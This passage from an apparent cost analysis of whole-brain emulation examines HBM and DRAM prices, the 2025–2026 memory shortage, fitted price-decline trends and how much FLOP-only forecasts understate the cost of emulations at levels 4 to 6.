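HBM starts as ordinary DRAM circuitry. The maker cuts thousands of vertical channels through each chip, fills them with metal, and stacks up to 16 chips on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. The maker must bond the chips precisely enough for the channels to line up. Ma and Patterson attribute the rising price of HBM to the difficulty of manufacturing and packaging taller stacks of denser chips.

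Stacking also raises the chance of a fault. If each layer has a 99% chance of being sound and properly bonded, and one bad layer ruins the stack, then 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of 12-layer stacks work, and 85% of 16-layer stacks. At 98% per layer, the figures fall to 78% and 72%. The price of the working stacks has to cover the cost of the ruined ones. New generations start with lower yields, and *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that the time needed to raise yields is one reason for the current shortage.

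The base die costs the same regardless of the number of layers. The market research firm TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer ones, because fewer layers share the base die. If prices are proportional to costs, a stack's fixed costs equal the cost of three to eight layers of DRAM, or 20 to 40% of the cost of a 12-layer stack.

HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to a Micron executive cited by Rojas. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's estimate as three to four times. Wafers are the silicon discs on which chips are printed, and each memory factory can process only a limited number of them a month, so a maker that produces one more gigabyte of HBM gives up about three gigabytes of DDR5.

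### How the HBM premium has changed

These costs suggest that HBM should sell for at least three times the price of ordinary DRAM, and it probably did until 2025. HBM has no public market price because makers sell it only to companies that build AI accelerators, under confidential contracts. Stanford notes that the published figures are estimates by analysts such as TrendForce and SemiAnalysis.

Ma and Patterson show that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of DDR4 fell by 46% from 2022 to 2025. Ignoring the one-year difference between the periods, the ratio of HBM's price to that of ordinary DRAM grew by a factor of about 2.5. For 2026, TrendForce puts the average price of HBM at $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.40 per gigabyte, and the price of HBM4 at $16.40 or more per gigabyte. HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments, so the older generations must average about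 $12 per gigabyte. A 64 GB kit of DDR5 cost about $240 in September 2025, or $3.75 per gigabyte. If the older HBM cost about the same in 2025 as in 2026, it was around three times as expensive as retail DDR5 in 2025.

At the end of 2025, DDR5 chips cost less than $13 per gigabyte under contract, close to the 2026 average for HBM. By October 2026, their contract price had more than doubled to $26, making them more expensive than HBM. Micron had committed all of its 2026 HBM output under fixed-price contracts, so its HBM price could not rise with DRAM prices.

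The table uses TrendForce's estimates for HBM. For DDR5 in 2027, it starts from the October contract price and applies TrendForce's forecast of quarterly price rises, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). This gives an average of $28 to $31 for the year.

| HBM generation and year | HBM, $ per GB | DDR5, $ per GB | HBM price ÷ DDR5 price |
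|---|---|---|---|
| Before HBM4, 2025 | about 12 | 3.75 (retail) | about 3 |
| Before HBM4, 2026 | about 12 | 26 | 0.5 |
| HBM4, 2026 | 16.40 or more | 26 | 0.6 or more |
| All HBM, 2027 forecast | 29.60 | 28–31 | about 1 |
| HBM4, 2027 forecast | 24–44 | 28–31 | 0.8–1.6 |
| HBM4E, asking price | 40 or more | 28–31 | 1.3 or more |

Customers are now testing HBM4E, the next version. The 2027 range for HBM4 works out to $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, but the average is unlikely to be as low as $3. HBM4 should make up 51% of shipments, so if it averaged $3, older generations would have to average more than $4.40 for the overall average to reach $3.70. Unless older HBM sells for more than newer HBM, HBM4 has to average at least $3.70 per gigabit, or about $30 per gigabyte. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean report that a 36 GB stack will go from $600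 to $1,300, or from about $17 to $36 per gigabyte, which is in the upper part of the range.

HBM's price premium over DDR5 has disappeared for now, but it will probably come back. The wafers for one gigabyte of HBM could instead make three gigabytes of DDR5, which would sell for $78 at the October price. That is well above even the $44 for HBM4, so makers have good reason to ask for more when contracts are renewed. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) also describes the rise in DDR5 prices as giving SK Hynix leverage to raise the price of HBM4. The gap could last for a few years, because makers can't quickly convert stacking lines to other work and have promised much of their output to particular customers. Over a decade or more, it is safer to assume that HBM will cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 than to use the ratios of 2026 and 2027.

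### Memory bought inside an accelerator

Someone who wants HBM for an emulation usually has to buy it as part of a finished accelerator. The effective price of the memory is then

effective price per gigabyte = price of the accelerator ÷ its gigabytes of memory

This figure applies only to a memory-bound emulation. If the emulation is compute-bound, the processors bought for arithmetic already include enough memory. The 9.2 million Rubins that a level 5 model needs at the general 32-bit rate would hold about 2,600 PB, hundreds of times more than the model uses.

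NVIDIA does not publish a price for the Rubin. Schons assumes a few tens of thousands of dollars for a GPU. At $30,000, an H100 with 80 GB costs $375 per gigabyte of memory. A Rubin has 288 GB, so it would cost $139 per gigabyte at $40,000, and between $104 and $208 per gigabyte at prices from $30,000 to $60,000. Carlsmith's price of $10,000 for a V100 comes to $625 per gigabyte for the 16 GB version. The effective price per gigabyte has fallen from one generation to the next, even as HBM became more expensive, because the memory capacity of each GPU grew faster than its price.

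HBM makes up only a small part of what the buyer pays. A Rubin has eight stacks, which at $600 each cost NVIDIA about $4,800, or 12% of a $40,000 price. The rest pays for the processor, the packaging, and the company's other costs and profit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates HBM's share of the cost of making an accelerator, along with the shares of the processor, the packaging and other parts. Stanford publishes these quarterly estimates, which average over the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon according to how many each produces. They describe manufacturing cost, so a forecaster who wants to use them also needs the maker's profit margin. If HBM accounts for a share s of the manufacturing cost, and the maker keeps a fraction m of the selling price as gross margin, then

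effective price = HBM price ÷ (s × (1 − m))

If HBM makes up half of a GPU's manufacturing cost and the seller's margin is 75%, the buyer pays eight times the HBM price. With HBM at $16.70 per gigabyte, that is about $133 per gigabyte, close to the $139 per gigabyte for a Rubin priced at $40,000. The multiple would be 12 if HBM were a third of the manufacturing cost, and six if it were two-thirds.

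The same formula can be used to estimate how a rise in HBM prices could affect what the buyer pays. If a stack goes from $600 to $1,300, a Rubin costs NVIDIA $5,600 more to make. If NVIDIA passed on only that amount, the 28,000 Rubins that hold 8 PB would cost about $160 million more. To keep a 75% margin, it would have to charge $22,400 more per GPU, or about $630 million in all. NVIDIA may absorb some of the increase or use smaller stacks, which TrendForce expects chip makers to do.

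Memory makes up more than 12% of big buyers' spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and flash at 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecasts 68% for 2027. These figures include flash drives and ordinary server DRAM, so they don't measure HBM's share of an accelerator's cost.

### The price of 8 PB

The table shows the price of 8 million gigabytes of memory, Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 estimate. The price includes the memory, or the accelerators that contain it, but not servers, networks or buildings.

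| Way of buying | Dollars per GB | Cost of 8 PB |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 server modules, October 2026 contract price | 29–33 | $230–260 million |
| HBM4 alone, 2026 | 16.40 or more | $130 million or more |
| HBM4 alone, 2027 forecast | 24–44 | $190–350 million |
| Inside Rubins, at $30,000–60,000 each | 104–208 | $0.8–1.7 billion |
| Inside H100s, at $30,000 each | 375 | $3 billion |

Buying HBM4 on its own is the cheapest way to get the memory in 2026, but only companies that design their own accelerators can do this, and they must also pay for the rest of the chip. Other buyers must choose between DDR5 and finished accelerators. For the same amount of memory, DDR5 costs about a fifth as much as Rubin accelerators at $40,000 each, but it can run the emulation at about a twentieth of real-time speed.

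To run faster on DDR5, the buyer has to add modules for their bandwidth and leave most of their capacity empty. Running in real time would take 2.5 million modules, at a cost of about $5 billion. A Rubin GPU costs $40,000, or about $2 for each gigabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with about $40 for a DDR5 server module. For eight-byte records, Rubins are cheaper at speeds above about a fifth of real time.

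The choice is closer for the middle count of 5.4 PB, which allows 32 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses. Enough DDR5 modules to hold that much would cost about $170 million and run the emulation at a fifth of real time. Reaching real time would take five times as many modules, about 420,000, at $790 million to $880 million, compared with $750 million for 18,750 Rubins. Those DDR5 modules would also fill about 17,600 servers with 24 slots each, far more machines than the Rubins would need.

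## Fitting and extending the DRAM price trend

Nobody will buy memory for a human emulation in 2026, so a forecaster also needs the price of memory in 2035 or 2045. The usual method is to assume that the price falls by the same fraction r every year, fit r to past prices, and extend the result:

P(t) = P(0) × (1 − r)ᵗ

The tenfold time, D, is the number of years the price takes to fall by a factor of ten:

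D = −1 ÷ log₁₀(1 − r)

At a decline of 36% a year, prices fall tenfold in about 5 years. At 15% a year, this takes about 14 years. Sandberg and Bostrom used 4.8 years in 2008, which corresponds to a decline of 38% a year.

### How the choice of years changes the trend

*Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (Bergal 2020), from AI Impacts, fits this formula to two sets of prices, McCallum's retail series up to 2018 and average prices that Bergal extracted from a chart by the market research firm Objective Analysis.

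| Prices | Years fitted | Fall per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 years |
| Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 years |
| McCallum | from 2010 | 15% | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis | from 2010 | 12% | 18.5 years |

The slow years after 2010 barely affect the long fit. If prices had fallen tenfold every 4.8 years until 2010 and tenfold every 14 years from then to 2018, the average over the 61 years would still be tenfold every 5.3 years. But the choice of rate greatly changes the forecast. Extending the 5.1-year trend from 2018 to 2038 makes memory about 8,000 times cheaper, while the 14-year trend makes it 27 times cheaper and the 18.5-year trend 12 times cheaper.

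Bergal did not know where Objective Analysis got its prices. They may have come from McCallum, so the two datasets may not be independent evidence of the slowdown. Bergal converted all the prices to 2020 dollars. With inflation at about 2% a year, a real fall of 15% a year means the price buyers pay falls about 13% a year, or tenfold in 16 years.

Trends fitted over shorter windows can vary widely because memory prices go through large cycles. Battlepenguin's blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026) lists what one person paid for memory over the years, along with a price from March 2026. The table applies the formula to pairs of those prices.

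| Window | Dollars per GB, start and end | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to September 2020 | 10.31 to 3.56 | Tenfold fall in 3.8 years |
| December 2018 to July 2022 | 10.31 to 2.50 | Tenfold fall in 5.8 years |
| September 2020 to July 2022 | 3.56 to 2.50 | Tenfold fall in 12 years |
| December 2018 to March 2026 | 10.31 to 14.84 | 44% rise |
| July 2022 to March 2026 | 2.50 to 14.84 | Sixfold rise |

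A forecaster who started at the 2018 peak and stopped in 2022 would conclude that the old trend had returned. The price fell by a factor of four in those years, a drop that would take more than eight years at 15% a year. A window therefore has to begin and end at similar points in the cycle, as Bergal's window from 2010 roughly does. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie 2026), a history of memory booms for the research firm SemiAnalysis, places one price peak in the first half of 2010 and another in 2018.

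### Fitting prices up to 2026

Stanford has continued McCallum's series to 2026, but its latest prices are a poor basis for a new fit. Readers in vga1's forum thread *Historical memory prices 1960-2026* noticed that the most recent points are for DDR3, which is two generations behind DDR5, and that one from 2025 is for a single 2 GB module. The series records only the cheapest listing, which was often old stock once new memory became expensive. One reader quoted a low of $3.70 per gigabyte in October 2012 and a price of about $5.40 in February 2026. US consumer prices rose by about 40% in between, so the real price hardly changed in 13 years, even on this measure, which understates the price of new memory.

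A hypothetical series shows how much recent prices can change a fit. Suppose yearly prices from 2010 to 2025 followed the 14-year trend exactly and ended at $2 per gigabyte. Adding a price of $20 for 2026, roughly the average for DDR5 under contract, lengthens the fitted time for a tenfold price drop from 14 years to about 20. Also adding $29 for 2027, in line with TrendForce's forecast, lengthens it to about 31. The first 16 years are the same in each case, so a fit that ends in 2026 or 2027 mostly reflects the height of the latest peak. The fits that stop in 2018 are a better guide to the underlying trend, and the rise since then needs separate treatment.

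### Why prices fell more slowly after 2010

Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which one transistor connects to the rest of the chip. For most of the industry's history, makers cut costs by shrinking these cells. According to Patel and colleagues, the number of bits in a given area doubled about every 18 months, or grew about tenfold every five years. That almost exactly matches the long-run fall in price per bit, as we would expect if the cost of processing a wafer stayed roughly constant while the number of bits on it grew.

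The capacitor then became hard to shrink. To read a cell, the chip connects its capacitor to a long wire called a bitline, and a circuit called a sense amplifier detects the change in the wire's voltage:

change on the bitline = V × C ÷ (C + B)

V is the voltage difference between the cell and the bitline, C is the cell's capacitance, and B is the bitline's capacitance, which is several times larger than C. If C shrinks along with the cell, the signal becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Manufacturers have kept C high enough by making the capacitors taller as they made them narrower. Patel and colleagues describe capacitors nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide, each holding only tens of thousands of electrons.

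DRAM density has reportedly only doubled over the past decade. If prices followed density alone, they would fall by about 7% a year and take 33 years to fall tenfold.

Each shrink also makes the wafer more expensive to process. For example, makers now print some layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires costly machines. Samsung's newest process, called 1c, yields about 70% more bits per wafer than 1a, two generations earlier. That would cut the cost per bit by 41% if the cost per wafer stayed the same, but by 24% if a 1c wafer cost 30% more to process.

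Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM suppliers in the mid-1990s and three or four today. The number fell because each slump drove out companies that could not afford the next generation of factories.

The slower price decline, slower density growth and smaller number of makers are well established, but it is less clear how much the lack of competition has slowed the price decline. After the 2018–2019 downturn, the remaining makers became more cautious about adding capacity, which keeps prices higher than they would otherwise be. Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional* raises the possibility that makers are deliberately keeping supply short.

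The price record doesn't suggest that market power caused the long slowdown. Prices fell by 12 to 15% a year from 2010, about twice as fast as density alone would allow. They also fell by three quarters between December 2018 and July 2022, when the same three companies already dominated the market. Physical limits are enough to explain the slowdown. Market concentration probably matters more for how high prices rise during a shortage, because buyers have few other suppliers and a new factory takes years to build.

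### The rise of 2025 and 2026

The rise started with older memory. *LPDDR4 / DDR4 Memory Spot Price Index*, a personal price tracker by kevinagomez, dates the loss of cheap supply to early 2025, when the Chinese maker CXMT switched production from DDR4 to DDR5. Samsung shipped its last DDR4 modules that December. According to PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*, the spot price of a 2 GB DDR4 chip rose from $3.20 ($1.60 per gigabyte) in March 2025 to $74.10 ($37 per gigabyte) in April 2026.

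DDR5 contract prices followed. The table combines chip prices from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* with module prices from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Slashdot's *Memory Prices Have Nearly Doubled Since Last Quarter* (2026). The last row is the October price from the previous section. Chip and module prices are not strictly comparable.

| Date | Product | Price | Dollars per GB |
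|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | DDR5 chip, 2 GB | $8.70 | 4.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | DDR5 server module, 64 GB | $450 | 7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | DDR5 server module, 64 GB | over $900 | over 14 |
| September 2026 | DDR5 chip, 2 GB | $48 | 24 |
| October 2026 | DDR5 chip, 2 GB | $52 | 26 |

Part of the cause is HBM, which uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. A maker that moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM therefore produces 13% fewer gigabytes in total. Demand for ordinary DRAM also grew quickly. Counterpoint's analysts attribute this to AI agents, which do much of their work on general-purpose servers with DDR5. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, yet HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster.

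Buyers were also competing for shrinking stocks, which Contrary Research reports fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced plans that would eventually use up to 900,000 wafers a month, when Samsung and SK Hynix had a combined capacity of about 1.3 million in early 2026. Contrary Research does not expect production for OpenAI to reach that level until around 2029, but the announcement raised prices immediately.

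According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 369% year on year to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4%. If both figures are for the same twelve months, the average price rose about 4.5-fold. Memory factories cost billions of dollars and already run at full capacity in a shortage, so higher prices cannot increase output much in the short run. Uptime Institute's *Rising cost of traditional IT* (2026) attributes the strong effect of small supply and demand imbalances on memory prices to this.

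Long-term contracts leave less memory for other buyers. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that large AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year agreements covering up to 70% of memory makers' capacity. *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT* (Li, 2026) puts the share of Samsung's planned 2027 output under such contracts at about 80%. If 75% of all memory is committed and total demand exceeds supply by 5%, demand for the remaining 25% exceeds supply by 20%. An emulation project would probably have to buy from that remaining 25%.

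### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly as the year goes on. EconoTimes reports that it forecasts increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Together, these would raise prices by 8 to 31% from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. Counterpoint expects smaller increases until the first quarter and stable prices around the middle of the year. The chairman of the module maker Transcend also expects prices to level off and sees little chance of a fall.

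Even forecasts for a few months ahead are uncertain. On 6 November, TrendForce said that price increases would accelerate in the first quarter of 2027. Twelve days later, it forecast a smaller rise for that quarter than for the previous one. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two to three quarters. They did not think the slower price growth of late 2026 meant that the shortage was easing.

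Most of the longer-term forecasts come from people with a stake in memory prices. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicts that the shortage will be worst in 2027 and that demand will exceed supply beyond 2030 (TechSpot, 2026). He may be right, but a memory maker negotiating multi-year contracts benefits if its customers expect a long shortage.

China is the most likely source of a large amount of new supply. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*, calls Chinese makers the biggest variable in the 2027 market. CXMT plans ten factories, and most of their capacity should become available within two years, according to EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* (2026). In the same article, a former president of the Taiwanese maker Nanya says the factories could put downward pressure on contract prices if they succeed. CXMT also has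 money for construction, having raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8 billion) when it listed its shares.

CXMT aims for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030. If the other makers' output stayed the same, CXMT would add as much as 43% to their combined supply. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, reports that CXMT's plans depend on advanced chipmaking tools, which it has trouble buying. TechNews' *中國記憶體擴產推進，業者看有效產能釋出仍需時間* (2026) reports that people in the industry expect usable capacity to take time, since a new factory also has to reach good yields. CXMT's new capacity is therefore more likely to affect prices from 2028 on than in 2027.

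### A cycle or a lasting change

Memory has had shortages before, although less severe ones. Patel and colleagues find that earlier booms peaked and turned into slumps within one or two years, because high profits led manufacturers to build too much. For example, companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60%. Prices also fell sharply after the peaks of 2010 and 2018.

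Production costs leave a lot of room for DRAM prices to fall again. Counterpoint put makers' operating margins on DRAM at around 60% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when server modules sold for about $7 per gigabyte. This implies a production cost of roughly $2.80 per gigabyte, including overheads. The estimate is crude, because the margin is an average over many products. But server modules sold for $29 to $33 per gigabyte in October 2026, so if production costs have not changed much, the price could fall by about nine-tenths before makers started to lose money.

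Patel and colleagues think that this boom will be larger and longer than earlier ones. Density now grows too slowly to relieve the shortage as it once would have, so extra supply has to come from new factories. Long-term contracts also make it less likely that customers will suddenly stop buying. But these contracts also give makers the confidence to build, and much of the demand depends on continued spending on AI. If that spending fell when the new factories opened, the slump could be severe.

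Some of the change will probably last, but the evidence is much stronger for a slow rate of decline than for a permanently high price. The slow decline has continued for over a decade and has a physical cause, while the high price depends on a shortage that makers can end by building factories. They have a strong incentive to do so when a gigabyte sells for about ten times its cost. It is much harder to say when the price will come down, and an emulation project that had to buy memory in 2028 might still pay close to today's price.

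### Testing the 2008 projection

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy the 8,000 TB of memory needed for a level 4 emulation by 2019, which requires a price of $0.125 per gigabyte. The table compares their trend with actual memory prices. The retail prices come from Battlepenguin. The 2023 figure comes from Counterpoint, whose research director says DRAM once sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. The lower end of that range, $1.60 per gigabyte, is a reasonable estimate for the low point of the last slump.

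| Date | Price on the 2008 trend | Actual price per GB | Actual price ÷ trend | Cost of 8,000 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018, retail | $0.14 | $10.31 | 75 | $82 million |
| September 2020, retail | $0.06 | $3.56 | 60 | $28 million |
| 2023, approximate low | $0.016 | $1.60 | 100 | $13 million |
| March 2025, DDR4 spot | $0.007 | $1.60 | 230 | $13 million |
| October 2026, DDR5 contract | $0.003 | $26 | 8,000 | $210 million |

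In 2019, prices were falling from the first of these figures towards the second, so 8,000 TB cost between $28 million and $82 million that year. Agentic Sciences' *Memory Price Index* (2026), which is partly reconstructed, also shows prices peaking at about $8 per gigabyte in 2017 and 2018 and falling in 2019. Even at the lowest price before the recent rise, the memory cost 13 times as much as the roadmap allowed.

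The projection was wrong because it extended a rate of price decline that ended within about two years of publication, not because of its starting price. Working backwards from $0.125 in 2019 gives about $20 per gigabyte in 2008, which matches the paper's judgement that $1 million could already buy the 50 TB for level 3. The decline had lasted for half a century, and nothing in the price data up to 2008 showed that it was about to end.

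Most of the 8,000-fold gap also dates from before the current shortage. By March 2025, when prices were still near their low, memory already cost 230 times the trend price. Since then the actual price has risen 16-fold and the trend price has halved, which accounts for the rest. At $26 per gigabyte, DDR5 now costs slightly more than Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 starting price, though somewhat less after inflation. TechSpot reports a similar comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who found that memory prices were back at 2007 levels.

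If DRAM prices keep following their trend since 2010, a tenfold error in the memory requirement also moves the projected date by 14 to 18.5 years, rather than the five years in the roadmap.

### Three price scenarios

A price scenario needs a starting price and a tenfold time:

P(year) = P(2026) × 10^(−(year − 2026) ÷ D)

In the old trend, the price falls tenfold every 5.1 years, AI Impacts' long-run figure. In the post-2010 trend, it falls tenfold every 14 years, and in the flat scenario it stays constant. The main version starts from the October 2026 contract price of $26 per gigabyte for DDR5. The alternative starts from $2 per gigabyte, the middle of Counterpoint's earlier range of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, to show what would happen if the recent rise reversed completely. All prices are in 2026 dollars.

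| Scenario | 2035, from $26 | 2045, from $26 | 2035, from $2 | 2045, from $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | $0.45 | $0.005 | $0.03 | $0.0004 |
| Post-2010 trend | $5.90 | $1.10 | $0.46 | $0.09 |
| Flat | $26 | $26 | $2 | $2 |

With the 18.5-year fit instead of the 14-year one, the post-2010 projection starting at $26 would be higher, at about $8.50 in 2035 and $2.40 in 2045. HBM would probably cost at least three times as much.

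A return to the old trend now looks very unlikely, because makers would have to increase density a hundredfold per decade again, or find an equally large saving, when density has only doubled with the present type of cell. A flat price of $26 until 2045 is also unlikely, because it assumes makers could charge about ten times their costs for two decades without anyone building enough factories to compete the price down. But $26 is a reasonable assumption for a purchase in the next year or two.

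The post-2010 trend is the best guide to prices in 2035 and 2045. On that trend, the projections depend heavily on the starting price, because the 13-fold difference between $26 and $2 per gigabyte equals almost 16 years of decline, compared with less than six years on the old trend. The most plausible range is therefore about $0.50 to $6 per gigabyte in 2035 and $0.10 to $1.10 in 2045. The lower end is more likely if the shortage ends as earlier ones did.

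These scenarios also give new dates for when the memory for Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation would cost $1 million, which requires a price of $0.125 per gigabyte. Starting from $26 per gigabyte, the price would reach that level in about 2038 on the old trend and about 2058 on the post-2010 trend. Starting from $2, it would reach it in about 2032 and 2043, respectively. The price would never fall that far in the flat scenario.

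### Emulation memory and the world's output

Market prices only apply to a buyer who is small compared with the market. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026, $200 billion in revenue at an average of $1.90 per gigabit, imply sales of roughly 105 billion gigabits, or 13,000 PB. At that rate, the world's factories produce about 53,000 PB of DRAM a year, or 6 PB an hour. The table compares this output with the middle counts for levels 4 and 5 and the 2008 estimates for levels 6 to 8.

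| Level of detail | Memory (PB) | Share of a year's DRAM output | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 5.4 | 0.01% | 54 minutes |
| 5, electrophysiology | 7.2 | 0.014% | 72 minutes |
| 6, metabolites | 1,000 | 1.9% | 7 days |
| 7, proteins | 10,000 | 19% | 10 weeks |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 100,000 | 190% | 1.9 years |

Buying the memory for one emulation at level 4 or 5 would not noticeably affect the price. Even the high count for level 5, 72 PB, is half a day's output. A level 6 order would equal about half of the past year's growth in shipments and would probably raise prices in a market as tight as the present one. A level 7 order would take almost a fifth of the industry's annual output, so the price scenarios no longer apply. The project would have to pay for new factories or spread its purchases over many years. If the memory had to be HBM, each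 of these orders would take about three times as much of the industry's wafer capacity.

Supply also limits the number of emulations. A year of the world's DRAM production would hold fewer than 10,000 level 4 emulations at 5.4 PB each, or about 38,000 at the low count of 1.4 PB, even if none of it went to phones, computers or AI. A large population of emulations would need a much bigger memory industry or a way to store each one in far fewer bytes.

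## Projecting the total and measuring the error of a FLOP-only forecast

A full projection adds a memory bill to the arithmetic bill. Suppose an emulation needs F FLOP/s and M bytes, one FLOP/s costs a, and one byte costs p. If the buyer can purchase arithmetic and memory separately, then

cost = F × a + M × p

A FLOP-only forecast includes only the first term. Dividing the full cost by that term gives the understatement factor:

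understatement factor = 1 + (M ÷ F) × (p ÷ a)

M ÷ F is the emulation's bytes per FLOP/s, and p ÷ a is the number of FLOP/s that the price of one byte would buy. The emulation fixes M ÷ F, while p ÷ a changes every year. If a dollar buys a fraction g more FLOP/s each year and the price of memory falls by a fraction r, then the part of the factor above 1 is multiplied each year by

(1 + g) × (1 − r)

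The factor stays constant if the two prices fall at the same pace, and grows if arithmetic gets cheaper faster than memory.

In 2008, at 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar, the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 4 cost about $430 billion, while the 8 PB of memory cost less than $200 million. Memory was well under a thousandth of the total, so leaving it out barely changed the total. In late 2026, the same memory costs $208 million at the DDR5 contract price, while the arithmetic costs about $8 million.

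Cloud companies' budgets show a milder version of the same effect. TrendForce expects the largest companies to raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027, while memory and flash rise from 47% to 68% of that spending. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and flash and $53 to everything else. In 2027 those figures would be $102 and $48. A budget that left out memory and flash would be too low by a factor of 1.9 in 2026 and 3.1 in 2027.

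### The price of arithmetic

Epoch AI estimates how much computing a dollar buys by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by what buyers spent on them. To compare chips that use different number formats, it measures performance in bit-operations, which multiply each operation by the length of its numbers in bits. In 2025 dollars, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Dividing the later figure by 16 gives about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar on 16-bit numbers.

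In Epoch's fitted trend, price-performance rises 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives the same figure. Twelve quarters is a short record for a projection to 2045, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year. But Epoch also finds that NVIDIA's recent GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years.

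At this rate, the price-performance of arithmetic rises tenfold every 5.8 years, which is between the 3.7 and 6.4 years that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. It has therefore improved about as fast as they expected, unlike that of memory.

Extending the trend by one year gives 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2026. A Rubin at $40,000 provides 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, so the estimate is reasonable for a current chip.

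These are prices for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which most brain simulators can't use. At the general 32-bit rate, a $40,000 Rubin supplies about 3.3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, one-fortieth of the trend figure. General 32-bit arithmetic per dollar is also improving more slowly. It rose by at most half between the H100 and the Rubin, while the 16-bit figure roughly tripled.

### Levels 4, 5 and 6 up to 2045

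The projection below uses Epoch's 49% trend for arithmetic and the three memory price scenarios, which all start at $26 per gigabyte in 2026.

| Price | 2026 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar, 16-bit | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| DRAM per GB, old trend | $26 | $0.45 | $0.005 |
| DRAM per GB, post-2010 trend | $26 | $5.90 | $1.10 |
| DRAM per GB, flat | $26 | $26 | $26 |

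The requirements come from the 2008 roadmap. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 8 PB, level 5 needs 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (the corrected figure) and 10 PB, and level 6 needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s and 1,000 PB. Three values in a cell are for the old trend, the post-2010 trend and flat prices, in that order. The full cost is the arithmetic cost plus the memory cost.

| Level | Year | Arithmetic bill | Memory bill | Understatement factor |
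|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2026 | $7.7 million | $208 million | 28 |
| 4 | 2035 | $210,000 | $3.6 million / $47 million / $208 million | 18 / 220 / 980 |
| 4 | 2045 | $3,900 | $39,000 / $9.1 million / $208 million | 11 / 2,300 / 53,000 |
| 5 | 2026 | $9.2 billion | $260 million | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2035 | $250 million | $4.5 million / $59 million / $260 million | 1.02 / 1.2 / 2.0 |
| 5 | 2045 | $4.7 million | $49,000 / $11 million / $260 million | 1.01 / 3.4 / 56 |
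| 6 | 2026 | $77 trillion | $26 billion | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2035 | $2.1 trillion | $450 million / $5.9 billion / $26 billion | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.01 |
| 6 | 2045 | $39 billion | $4.9 million / $1.1 billion / $26 billion | 1.0 / 1.03 / 1.7 |

At level 4, a FLOP-only forecast is too low by a factor of 28 today. On the post-2010 trend, the cost of memory grows 26% a year relative to the cost of arithmetic, so the factor passes 200 by 2035. If memory prices returned to the pre-2010 trend, the factor would shrink slowly, because memory would again get cheaper slightly faster than arithmetic.

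At level 5, the FLOP-only forecast is nearly right today but becomes less accurate over time. If memory prices follow their post-2010 trend, memory will cost as much as arithmetic by about 2041. At level 6, arithmetic costs so much more than memory that the forecast stays accurate until 2045 in every scenario except flat memory prices, which are unlikely to last that long.

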